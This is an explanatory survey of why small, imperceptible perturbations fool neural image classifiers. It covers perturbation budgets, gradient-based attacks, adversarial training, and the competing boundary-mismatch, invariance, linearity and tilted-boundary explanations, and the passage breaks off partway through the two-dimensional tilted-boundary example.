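# Why tiny, imperceptible changes fool neural networks: mismatched decision boundaries and other explanations

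## What adversarial examples are and what an explanation must account for

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model's answer becomes wrong while the correct answer stays the same. In the best-known cases, an attacker takes a photograph that a neural network labels correctly and shifts the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice. The network then gives a different label, often with high confidence. Researchers have known of this effect in image networks since 2013. The usual explanation is that the boundary a network learns between categories differs from the one people would draw. Whether that is enough depends on how well it accounts for what researchers have observed, some of which is stranger than the fact that networks make mistakes.

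### Classifiers, boundaries and budgets

An image classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of tiny colour photographs in ten categories, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. A photograph from the larger ImageNet collection, at the common size of 224 × 224 pixels, has 150,528. The classifier is a function that turns this list into one score per category, and its output is the category with the highest score. A last step usually converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the largest probability is called the network's "confidence".

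Every possible image is then a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list, and the classifier divides that space into regions, one for each category. The decision boundary is the set of points where the two highest scores tie. If each score is a weighted sum of pixel values, the boundary between two categories is flat, but in a deep network it can curve. An attack moves an image's point a short distance across the boundary, so we first have to define "short".

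Most papers measure the size of a change with one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, measured by the chosen norm. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard that fixes ε at 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and at 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

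Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 allows eight steps up or down. A red value of 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128, a shift of up to about 3% of the full range. The limit applies to each value separately, so all 3,072 can change by the full amount at once, which gives the change an ℓ2 length of 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74. The ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is much tighter overall. Spread evenly, it allows a little over two steps per value, but an attacker can also use all of it to move one value by half its range.

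The perturbation budgets Croce and colleagues adopted rest on the assumption that every image within them keeps its true label, a looser condition than invisibility. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) objects that attacks at 8/255 are unrealistically strong, since even simple detection programs catch nearly all of them. This is a fair criticism of the benchmark as a model of real attackers, but it does little to resolve the puzzle, because much smaller changes also fool networks. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the output of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, with a perturbation no larger than the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

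### The discovery and the pocket hypothesis

Two groups arrived at adversarial examples in 2013 from different directions. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) came from computer security, where spammers and malware writers already altered their products to get past filters. Its attacker starts from a malicious file and looks for the version with the lowest "malicious" score within a maximum distance of the original. The procedure takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest, pulls the result back if it exceeds the allowed distance, and repeats. On handwritten digits, it produced a "3" that a linear classifier took for a "7", though it only weakly resembled one. On PDF files, where the attacker could add keywords but remove nothing, five to ten additions got malware past a linear classifier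 almost every time. An attacker without access to the classifier did nearly as well by training a substitute on 100 samples.

Those changes did not have to be invisible, but in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for changes that people could hardly see, and gave adversarial examples their name. They picked a wrong label in advance and searched for the smallest change, by the ℓ2 norm, that made the network give that label while keeping all pixel values valid. An exact search is too hard, so they used an optimiser that traded off the size of the change against the network's loss on the wrong label. They tested this on small networks for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, on the ImageNet network AlexNet, and on a network with about a billion parameters that had learned from YouTube images. The search succeeded on every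 sample. AlexNet labelled the altered versions of randomly chosen photographs "ostrich" in every case, at an average distortion of 0.0065, or under two steps on the 0–255 scale.

In the digit experiments, adversarial changes with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times larger made the digits hardly readable, but the network's accuracy was still 51%.

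These findings were hard to reconcile with the networks' test scores. The better digit networks misclassified fewer than 2% of new images, yet every new image had a misclassified image very close to it. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that the errors lie in "pockets" of extremely low probability, which would be too rare to turn up in a test set but so finely scattered that one lies near virtually every image. They compared the pockets to the rational numbers, which come arbitrarily close to every point on the number line although a point picked at random is practically never rational. They added that they had no deep understanding of how often such errors occur.

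The guess would explain how an accurate network can be fragile, but the same paper contains evidence against it. If pockets are accidents of one network's training, a second network should not share them. Szegedy and colleagues split the digit data into two halves and trained networks on each. They then enlarged the perturbations that fooled one network to a typical change of 0.1 per pixel and tested them on others. The error rate was 98% in a network of a different shape trained on the same half, and 43% in one trained on the other half. Random noise of the same size caused an error rate below 3%.

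To examine the shape of the errors, Goodfellow and colleagues moved a digit image along a single adversarial direction and found wrong answers over a wide, unbroken range of distances. They also combined twelve separately trained networks, which should cancel errors peculiar to any one of them, but the combination still erred on 91.1% of the images they built against it. The comparison with rational numbers also cannot hold literally, because a network's scores vary continuously. If a wrong category has strictly the highest score at one point, it also has the highest score in a small ball around that point. The observation behind the pocket hypothesis, that random sampling rarely finds these regions, still stands, but it needs a different explanation because the regions are broad.

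### How attackers find them and how training resists them

Training a network uses a loss, a number that is large when the network's answer is wrong, and the gradient of that loss, which lists how fast the loss rises or falls as each weight changes. The same method can hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient for the pixels instead. This gives one number per pixel value, positive if brightening it raises the loss and negative if darkening it does. An ℓ∞ constraint limits the change to each value separately, so the most damaging small change moves every value by the full limit, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. The fast gradient sign method makes this change in a single step. The gradient describes the loss only near the current image, so stronger attacks take small steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

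Projected gradient descent is the standard attack of this sort. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step of it, in slightly simplified notation, as

x′ = Π[ x + α · sign(∇L(x)) ]

where x is the current image, ∇L(x) the gradient of the loss with respect to its pixels, and α the step size. The projection Π moves any value that has left the budget back to the budget's edge. On CIFAR-10 the attack starts from a random point within a budget of 8 and takes 7 or 20 steps of size 2. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. That is decent evidence that other gradient-based attacks will not do much better, though it cannot exclude a few isolated points that are far worse.

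Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after the strongest attack tried within the budget. Ideally the figure would cover every allowed perturbation, but Croce and colleagues note that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which makes it impractical. Published figures are therefore upper bounds that a better attack could lower. Many defences have looked more robust than they were because they were tested with weak attacks. RobustBench guards against this with AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, each run on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier ones.

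The attack also supplies a defence. Adversarial training means training a model on perturbed inputs chosen during training to raise its loss. Mądry and colleagues state the goal as a nested problem:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the network's weights, δ for the perturbation and y for the correct label. The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization is ordinary training. In practice, for each batch of images, the program perturbs the images by running projected gradient descent against the current network, then updates the weights on the perturbed images with their correct labels.

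### Five facts to explain

Almost every correctly classified image has an adversarial example nearby. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images and 0% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) reports a similar result for face recognition, where two undefended networks with test accuracies of about 95% misclassified all 1,024 attacked images at practically the same budget. A 5% error rate already implies that some errors exist, so an explanation must account for why they lie so close to nearly every image.

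Random noise of the same size is mostly harmless. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines robustness to noise as the probability that a random perturbation leaves the answer correct, and robustness to attack as the absence of any harmful perturbation. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) cites theoretical results that the gap between the two grows with the square root of the number of dimensions when perturbations are measured in the ℓ2 norm. That square root is 28 for a digit image, about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, and nearly 390 for an ImageNet photograph. These figures give only orders of magnitude, but they fit reasonably well with the digit network that was still correct half the time under noise sixteen times the size of the adversarial perturbation.

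Training on random noise does not make a network robust to adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues trained digit classifiers on two kinds of random noise, and their error rates under attack were 86.2% and 90.4%, compared with 89.4% without noise training. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) describes earlier work in which training on random perturbations improved resistance to noise but left worst-case robustness near zero.

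The perturbations that fool ordinary networks look like noise to people, and Szegedy and colleagues had to magnify theirs tenfold to display them. The clearest example involves a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s, a model simple enough for Goodfellow and colleagues to write down the worst possible ℓ∞ perturbation exactly. That perturbation raised the classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99%, yet people can still read the altered digits and would not readily connect the pattern with the difference between a 3 and a 7. So the direction that most affects the classifier's output means little to a person. This mismatch can't be an artifact of a search procedure, because the perturbation was calculated exactly.

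Adversarial examples transfer, meaning that a perturbation made for one model often works against another. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) built adversarial images on four ordinary ImageNet networks and tested them on eight larger ones of various designs, which classified only 32.88% of the images correctly on average. The perturbation budget was large, at 16/255, and the attack transfers between designs better than projected gradient descent does. In medical imaging, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) found that 91.1 to 93.4% of attacks transferred between vision transformers, and 72 to 82.4% between convolutional networks, an older family of designs. The rates vary a great deal with the budget, the attack and the pair of models, so an explanation should account for transfer but also allow for it to be partial.

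Adversarial training only partly solves the problem. In early experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, it cut a digit network's error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the attack was the same one-step method they had used in training. Mądry and colleagues later found that networks trained on large one-step perturbations had no resistance to projected gradient descent, a stronger attack. Training against that attack gave 89.3% robust accuracy on digits, with perturbations of up to 0.3. On CIFAR-10 it gave only 45.8%, and accuracy on unaltered images fell from 95.2% to 87.3%. Later work has raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but even the most robust of the 98 models compared in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gets about a quarter of test images wrong under attack. On unaltered images, these models score on average 7.6 points lower than ordinary networks of the same or similar design.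 An explanation must allow for the fact that adversarial training reduces the problem considerably but doesn't remove it, and lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

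## The mismatch explanation: learned and true boundaries

The usual explanation of adversarial examples compares two ways of labelling images. Let f be the model, which gives every possible image x a label f(x). Let h be the intended labelling, so that h(x) is the answer a careful person would give. The error region is the set of all images on which the two differ:

E = { x : f(x) ≠ h(x) }

Now take an image x that the model labels correctly, so that f(x) = h(x). An adversarial example for x is an image x′ with

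‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, h(x′) = h(x) and f(x′) ≠ h(x′)

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, give almost exactly this definition, with human vision as an example of h.

Every adversarial example therefore lies in the error region. If f and h agreed on all images, no adversarial example could exist. In an adversarial example, the model's label changes between x and x′ while the correct label doesn't, so the learned boundary separates two images that should have the same label. This mismatch follows from the definition of an adversarial example, so it holds for every classifier and explains very little. To explain more, we need to know where the error region lies and why it comes so close to nearly every image.

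Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, define a quantity that makes this question precise. In the notation used here, it is

Risk(ε) = the probability, for a randomly drawn x, that some x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε has f(x′) ≠ h(x′)

The chance that a random image lies within ε of the error region equals the ordinary error rate when ε = 0. In ordinary image networks, it rises from a few per cent to nearly 100% while ε is still very small.

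Researchers often can't compare f(x′) with h(x′), because nobody has labelled the altered image. As Diochnos and colleagues describe, some instead count any change from the model's earlier answer f(x) as an error, and others count any departure from the original's label h(x). Both shortcuts give the right result if the model was correct about x and the true label does not change within the budget. But if two images with different true labels lie within ε of each other, both shortcuts count even a classifier equal to h as fragile, because it labels the two images differently.

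Suggala and colleagues argue that this flaw lies behind claims of an inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness. They proved that, under the condition h(x′) = h(x), a classifier can be both robust and as accurate as the data permit. The proof allows any possible classifier and assumes that h is as accurate as any labelling can be. It shows that the definition doesn't force a trade-off, but it doesn't explain why adversarial training lowers accuracy in practice, even when the perturbations are too small to alter what people see.

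### The two-boundary picture

The picture most people have in mind comes from work by Nicolas Papernot, Ian Goodfellow and their co-authors. *Breaking things is easy* (Papernot and Goodfellow, 2016) described an adversarial perturbation as a push that takes an input across the model's decision boundary, and drew it in two dimensions. *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* (Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot, 2018) drew two lines, a "task decision boundary" and a "model decision boundary" that only approximates it. Attackers exploit the error between the two. The article gives three reasons for the error: the model learns from few samples, its design limits the boundaries it can form, and training finds imperfect parameter values.

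On this account, more data, more flexible models and better optimisation should all narrow the gap. The drawing also suggests that errors occur near the task boundary, among inputs that are hard to classify anyway. Yet the altered stop sign in the article's own example looks like any other stop sign, and a network classifies it as a yield sign. According to the caption, all examples are "close" to decision boundaries in higher dimensions. That may well be true, but it is the fact that needs explaining, and a two-dimensional drawing can't show why it holds.

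Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) argue instead, in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, that a robust model must give good outputs for every possible input, but in practice models work well on only a very small share of those inputs. The mismatch would then lie mostly in the vast part of image space that training never reaches. The theorem of Suggala and colleagues supports this view, because high accuracy on natural images constrains a classifier only where natural images occur, so two equally accurate classifiers can disagree everywhere else.

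These two versions of the explanation lead to different predictions. If the errors lie in a thin strip along the true boundary, attacks should succeed mainly on images that people also find hard to classify. If the errors lie in regions the training data doesn't cover, attacks should succeed on easy images as well.

### A task with a computable true boundary

Testing this requires knowing where the true boundary lies, and nobody knows that for photographs. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) therefore introduces a task for which a program can compute the correct answer. Each image is a 60 × 60 pixel greyscale drawing of a curve, and the task is to decide whether the curve crosses itself.

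The program makes each drawing from a list of random numbers, the latent code. In the version that Kindermans and Staats analysed, the code has 1,200 numbers, which set the size, frequency and phase of 300 waves that add up to a curve. The program computes 100 points on the curve, joins them with straight lines and checks for a crossing, which determines the label. Then it shades each pixel according to its distance from the nearest point. Gradients can pass back through the whole process, so an attacker can alter the latent code instead of the pixels. An altered code always yields another genuine drawing. The set of all genuine drawings is this task's data manifold, the thin part of image space near which natural inputs lie.

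Kindermans and Staats trained a ResNet-34, a common image network, on 66 million drawings without repeating any. The ImageNet training set is about 55 times smaller. The network classified 98.75% of new drawings correctly, compared with 89.35% for the same network trained on about 33,000 drawings. They measured a drawing's difficulty by its distance from the true boundary, which is the size of the smallest change to the latent code that makes the curve gain or lose a crossing. To find this distance, they tried nine sizes of change, from 0.01875 to 4.8, and recomputed the true label each time. This method can overestimate the distance but not underestimate it.

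The network's ordinary mistakes fit the two-boundary explanation well. Of the drawings it misclassified, 53% lay within the smallest of these distances from the true boundary, compared with 6% of all drawings. In many of them, the crossing is hard to see.

Adversarial examples were not limited to hard cases. Kindermans and Staats attacked the pixels with an ℓ2 budget of 0.15, which, spread evenly, is less than one step of an 8-bit image file per pixel. Accuracy fell to 12.86%. The drawings whose predicted label changed were about as far from the true boundary as drawings in general, and their crossings were often more obvious than those in the ordinary mistakes. Although the network had seen an enormous amount of data and its ordinary mistakes were mostly on hard cases, almost any drawing had an adversarial example nearby.

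The attack was far less successful when they confined it to the manifold. They altered the latent code, recomputed the true label, and counted an error only if the network disagreed with the new label. Accuracy stayed at or above 94.8% for all nine sizes of change. Larger changes did not help the attacker, because they often changed the true label too, and some made the drawing easier to classify. The drawings on which the attack succeeded look ambiguous to people and lay closer to the true boundary than typical drawings. The sizes of changes in the latent code and in pixels are not comparable, but the contrast doesn't depend on matching them, because no size of latent change worked well.

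Kindermans and Staats then added random noise to the pixels of the training data so that it also covered the space around the manifold. The noise had a typical ℓ2 length of 4.8, 32 times the attack budget. Under the same pixel attack, accuracy rose from 12.86% to 92.84%, and the remaining errors were again concentrated near the true boundary. They attribute 92% of the successful attacks on the ordinary network to leaving the manifold. This is good evidence that, at least for this task, most of the mismatch lies where the network had no training examples.

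*A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk* (2022) formalizes such a division by separating in-manifold risk, which comes from changes along the manifold, from normal risk, which comes from changes at right angles to it.

Leaving the manifold cannot be the whole explanation, because it doesn't account for why some directions away from the manifold are so much worse than others. The drawings form a thin set in a space of 3,600 dimensions, so practically any change to the pixels moves a drawing off it, including random noise, which usually does little harm. Even in the noise-trained network, the attack did far more damage than random noise of the same length, although training had covered both equally well.

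Noise training is also unlikely to work this well on photographs. It barely helped the digit networks of Goodfellow and colleagues, and Kindermans and Staats note that a similar method had done much less for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. When they doubled the width and height of their own drawings, an ordinary network became more accurate on unaltered drawings (99.59%) but more vulnerable to pixel attacks. Noise training raised accuracy under attack to 88.52% for the same average change per pixel, somewhat less than with the original-size drawings. The volume around the manifold grows exponentially with the size of the attack, so covering it takes more and more examples, and Kindermans and Staats do not expect the method to scale indefinitely.

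### Errors in the opposite direction

The learned boundary can also fail to change where the true one does. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, call x′ an invariance-based adversarial example for x if

f(x′) = f(x) and h(x′) ≠ h(x)

The name extends the usual meaning of "adversarial example", since the correct label changes. But these images lie in the same error region, and Jacobsen and colleagues point out that a single misclassified image can count as either kind. Suppose a network labels a picture of a cat "dog". The picture is the usual kind of adversarial example relative to a cat picture that the network labels correctly, because only the network's answer differs between the two. It is the other kind relative to a correctly labelled dog picture, because the network gives both pictures the same label when it shouldn't.

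A model can therefore look very stable and still have errors close to almost every input. Diochnos and colleagues analyse rules over strings of on/off switches, and a small example of this kind shows how. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" when ten particular switches are all on and "no" otherwise, but the model has learned a rule that also requires thirty other switches to be on. Both rules give "no" for nearly all random strings, so the model is wrong on only about one string in a thousand. In a random string, about half of the model's forty switches are off, so changing its answer takes about 20 flips on average. But turning on the ten switches in the correct rule takes only about five flips, after which the correct answer is "yes" and the model's answer is still "no".

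Image networks can fail in this way too. Jacobsen and colleagues built an ImageNet classifier that converts an image into an equally long list of numbers and can run backwards to recover the image exactly. It classifies using only 1,000 of these numbers, one score per category. The researchers combined one image's scores with a second image's remaining numbers and ran the network backwards. The resulting pictures looked much like the second image but had exactly the first image's category scores. The classifier's 29.5% error rate was in line with those of ordinary networks, and a gradient-based search produced nearly the same effect in one of them, ResNet-152.

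Jacobsen and colleagues blame cross-entropy, the standard training loss. It rewards a network for predicting the label, but once a few features do that well, it gives no incentive to use the image's other information about the category. This explanation is plausible, but their experiment replaces nearly all of an image's content, so it provides little evidence about small changes.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues looked for the same failure in MNIST digits, with a fixed limit on how much each image could change. For each digit, their program found the closest image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and used it to alter the original within that limit. One author also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered images, and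 an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit.

At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, which Mądry and colleagues used for digits, 21% of the automatic attempts succeeded. At 0.4, 37% of the automatic attempts and 88% of the handmade images succeeded. So the true label sometimes changes within budgets that researchers had treated as harmless, and a model whose answer never changes must sometimes be wrong.

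One of the networks they tested came with a proof from its designers that, for 87% of the test digits, no change of up to 0.4 could make it give the wrong label. On the 100 automatically generated examples with changes of up to that size, its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but the people's labels only 63% of the time. On the handmade examples, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is sound, but it guarantees only that the network's answer won't change, which is useful only if the digit hasn't changed either.

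Training for robustness made this failure worse. When changes within a budget of 0.3 led people to relabel an image, an undefended network agreed with the new label 33% of the time, and a network adversarially trained at 0.3 never did. These percentages come from few images, but Tramèr and colleagues found the same tendency across networks trained at several budgets, including some below 0.1.

They trace the problem to how we measure distance. Call a distance "aligned" with h if every image is closer to all images of its own category than to any image of another. Pixel norms are not aligned. In one of their examples, replacing a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple is a change of ℓ2 length 19, yet random noise of that length is hardly visible. Suppose we require a model to keep its answer under every change up to some limit. A limit small enough to exclude the pineapple also excludes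 many larger changes that don't matter to people, and the model may still fail on those. Raising the limit to include them forces the model to treat the pineapple as a goldfinch.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task. Given such a distance and one labelled image from each category, we could classify any new image perfectly by finding the nearest labelled one. So we can't in general replace the condition h(x′) = h(x) with a rule about pixels, whichever norm we choose.

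Photographs are less affected for now because their perturbation budgets are much smaller. The usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10 is about a tenth of the digit budget, and Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which fooling people reliably took changes of 25/255. They have shown that excessive invariance is a real drawback of robustness for digits, but for photographs at standard budgets it is more a risk that stronger defences could bring.

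### Where the true label is unclear

Networks can confidently label images that have no correct label. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) altered CIFAR-10 pictures as heavily as possible without changing a network's originally correct label. The changes reached an ℓ2 length of about 16, or 32 times the standard limit, and the network's confidence stayed near 100%. In a pilot study with five people, recognition fell from 85% for unaltered pictures to 8% for the most altered ones. At the two largest sizes of change, people chose "cannot tell" in 78 to 83% of trials.

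Only five people were tested, but the drop is so large that a bigger study would probably find it too. Random noise of the same length made pictures about as hard for them to recognise, so the strange part is that the network's confidence stayed high. A network adversarially trained to 45% robust accuracy was just as easy to manipulate in this way. The effect was also specific to each network. On ImageNet photographs, a second network kept the original label for only about 10% of the altered images at one size and for none at the largest, whereas ordinary adversarial examples often transfer between networks.

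It isn't obvious that these answers belong in the error region. If a picture shows nothing recognisable, every category is wrong, but the network can't answer "none". Tramèr and colleagues add a "garbage class" to h for images that people can't label, and leave such images out of their definition of invariance-based examples. The model divides up all of image space, most of which looks like static, while h assigns categories only to a small part of it. The rest has no true boundary between categories to compare with the learned one.

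The boundaries between labels are also blurred. Kindermans and Staats mention an ImageNet photograph that prominently shows both a dog and a pile of cherries, and handwritten 1s and 7s that nobody can tell apart. In the study by Tramèr and colleagues, all the labellers agreed on 98 of 100 unaltered digits, but for 18 of 100 digits with a few altered pixels, no label reached the 70% agreement threshold. A different threshold would have put the "true" boundary in a different place.

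Even the drawings of curves have this problem, because the program can compute h only for images it could have drawn, and a drawing with altered pixels is not one of them. Kindermans and Staats say the true boundary is undefined in pixel space, which is why they measured distances in the latent code. An attacked drawing keeps its original label on the assumption that such a small change can't matter.

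For clear images, this assumption is safe. If people can't tell x from x′, any labelling based on what they see must give both the same label, and we don't need to know h anywhere else. But the assumption can't hold for every image. A long series of imperceptible steps leads from a 1 to a 7, and if each step preserved the label, the 1 and the 7 would have the same label. So either the label changes between two images that look the same, or the series passes through images whose label people disagree about.

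According to Suggala and colleagues, the difficulty disappears if there is zero probability of drawing an image that has a differently labelled image within the budget. Real collections probably don't meet this condition exactly, because some 1s and 7s are ambiguous. But a clear photograph of a stop sign has no differently labelled image within any budget too small for people to notice, so a network that labels the altered copy "yield" is wrong, however vague the boundary may be elsewhere.

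## The linear explanation and the tilted boundary

An image can leave the data manifold in thousands of directions, and most of them are harmless. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a few do so much damage because a classifier adds up thousands of pixel values, and tiny changes to them can have a large total effect if they all push its score the same way. This happens even in a classifier that only computes a weighted sum.

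### Many small changes that add up

Let x be the image and w the list of weights, one for each of the n pixel values. The score w·x is each pixel value times its weight, added up. A perturbation η changes the score by w·η. If no pixel value may change by more than ε, the largest possible increase comes from

η = ε · sign(w)

All n terms of the sum are then positive, and the score rises by

w·η = ε (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn

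where m is the average absolute weight.

If each pixel value instead moves up or down by ε at random, the terms have mixed signs and mostly cancel. When all weights have the same absolute size, the typical shift in the score is εm√n, so the attack moves the score √n times as far as the noise does. That ratio is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 388 for an ImageNet photograph. If the weights follow a bell curve, the ratio is about 20% lower. With weights of size 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the attack shifts the score of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.96 and the noise shifts it by about 0.017.

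The same cancellation explains why training on images with random noise added does little to protect a network against adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the noise has zero average effect on the score and often makes an image easier to classify, so the network rarely trains on hard cases.

### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network isn't a weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that it behaves much like one. A very common component, the rectified linear unit, passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Designers choose such components because nearly linear networks are easier to train. If a network is nearly linear around an image, the gradient of the loss plays the role of the weights, and the most damaging small change is

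η = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

This is the fast gradient sign method, with L again the loss, θ the network's weights and y the correct label.

In the best-known demonstration, GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence, then "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after a change with ε = 0.007. The change altered the unrounded numbers that the network receives. Goodfellow notes in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* that it is too small to alter the 8-bit version of the picture.

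On MNIST digits, with ε = 0.25, the method caused a 99.9% error rate in a linear classifier. A deep network made fewer errors, but its average confidence in those errors was 97.6%. The success of such a crude method fits the linear explanation, though the method would also work on a curved boundary that lay close enough. When Goodfellow and colleagues increased ε, the network's ten category scores changed in long straight segments, which is more direct evidence for the linear explanation.

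Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a radial basis function network, which gives a high score only to inputs near a stored central point. The attack made it misclassify 55.4% of digits, but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. But such models generalise poorly, and the deeper versions that resisted attack had high error rates even on their training data. The researchers concluded that networks are easy to fool because they are nearly linear, which is also why they are easy to train.

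### What linearity predicts about transfer

In a linear classifier, the worst perturbation depends only on the weights, so one pattern works against every image of a category. It also works against a second classifier if it pushes that classifier's score in the wrong direction and ε is large enough. This requires the two models to be similar, but not necessarily identical. *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (2018) gives an example of two linear classifiers where the first one's worst direction changes none of the second one's labels.

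Goodfellow and colleagues therefore also hypothesized that networks trained on the same task all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. To test this, they made adversarial digits for a deep network and gave them to a linear classifier and a radial basis function network. When the deep network and the linear classifier were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the deep network and the radial basis function network. The linear hypothesis predicts this difference, but Goodfellow and colleagues accept that the hypothesis doesn't explain all the shared mistakes.

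The evidence from larger networks is less favourable. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) compared several ImageNet models and found that, for most images, their gradients are almost at right angles to one another. The models may still share weights, because even a small cosine can matter in so many dimensions. Two random directions in a space of 150,528 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.003. If two networks' gradients had a cosine of 0.05, which would look like zero on most charts, a step along one gradient would shift the other network's score about 19 times as far as a random step of the same length. That shift would still be only a twentieth of the largest possible for a step of that length, which would explain why transfer tends to need larger perturbations.

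Shared directions exist in small networks. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) found that the perturbations that transfer between two networks that classify digits span a 25-dimensional space.

### Tanay and Griffin's objections

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) accept that the attack's shift grows with the number of pixels, n, but point out that the ordinary score w·x grows too. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, both grow in proportion to n, so their ratio stays the same.

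They tested this by enlarging handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, about 50 times as many inputs. They trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary to leave the widest possible gap between two categories, on each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Making 99% of the digits cross the boundary took a change with an ℓ2 length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Both work out to a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel, so adding pixels made almost no difference to how much each one had to change.

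Tanay and Griffin also constructed a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Each image has 100 × 100 pixels, and its left half is random noise. The right half is black in one category and white in the other. A support vector machine trained on 5,000 images of each kind learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. To move a black-sided image to the boundary, an attacker has to turn its right half grey, and moving it further turns that half white. A person would classify these altered images the same way. Since this classifier is linear and has 10,000 inputs, linearity and high dimensionality can't be enough to make a classifier fragile.

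Tanay and Griffin's last objection is that the perturbations that fool linear classifiers look different from those that fool deep networks. For the regularised linear classifier, the perturbation that turns a 3 into a 7 is easy to see and resembles the average 7 minus the average 3. Tanay and Griffin consider this pattern meaningful, though Goodfellow and colleagues had thought that people would not readily recognise it. The perturbations that fool GoogLeNet are invisible and look like static, so we may learn little about deep networks from a weakness of linear digit classifiers.

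The objection about resolution holds for their digits but not for deep networks in general. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) corrected the original argument by showing that the attack's shift should grow with √n, not n, because designers scale a layer's starting weights by roughly 1/√n, where n is its number of inputs. They then enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to as many as 256 by copying pixels, and trained a network on each size. Accuracy stayed the same, but vulnerability increased, and the summed absolute gradient grew in proportion to √n.

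Copied pixels contain no new information, so a network could average each group of copies and be no more fragile than before. Ordinary training did not find this solution, but strong adversarial training had about the same effect as shrinking the images back to their original size.

The result is similar when the extra pixels contain real detail. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank high-resolution images to four sizes, from 64 to 400 pixels per side, and attacked 16 networks at each size. For the most robust of them, the mean squared change needed for the attack to succeed on 90% of the images fell by a factor of about 6 to more than 20 as resolution rose, depending on the dataset. The typical change per pixel therefore fell by a factor of roughly 2.4 to 5.

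These results are consistent once we consider how well the weights line up with the differences between categories. In the enlarged digits, the weights line up well, so the useful signal grows as fast as the attack's effect. If many weights respond to patterns that hardly occur in the images, extra pixels increase the attack's effect much more than the signal. Tanay and Griffin describe this kind of misalignment in their alternative explanation.

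### A tilted boundary in two dimensions

Suppose that two categories have their centres at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and that every image has a first coordinate of exactly 1 or −1. The sensible boundary is the vertical axis, halfway between them. Now tilt the boundary by an angle θ around the origin. Its score becomes

x₁ cos θ + x₂ sin θ

This equals cos θ at the first centre and −cos θ at the second. Both centres stay on the correct side for any tilt below 90 degrees, but their distance from the boundary is cos θ, which falls from 1 with no tilt to 0.5 at 60 degrees and about 0.10 at 84 degrees.

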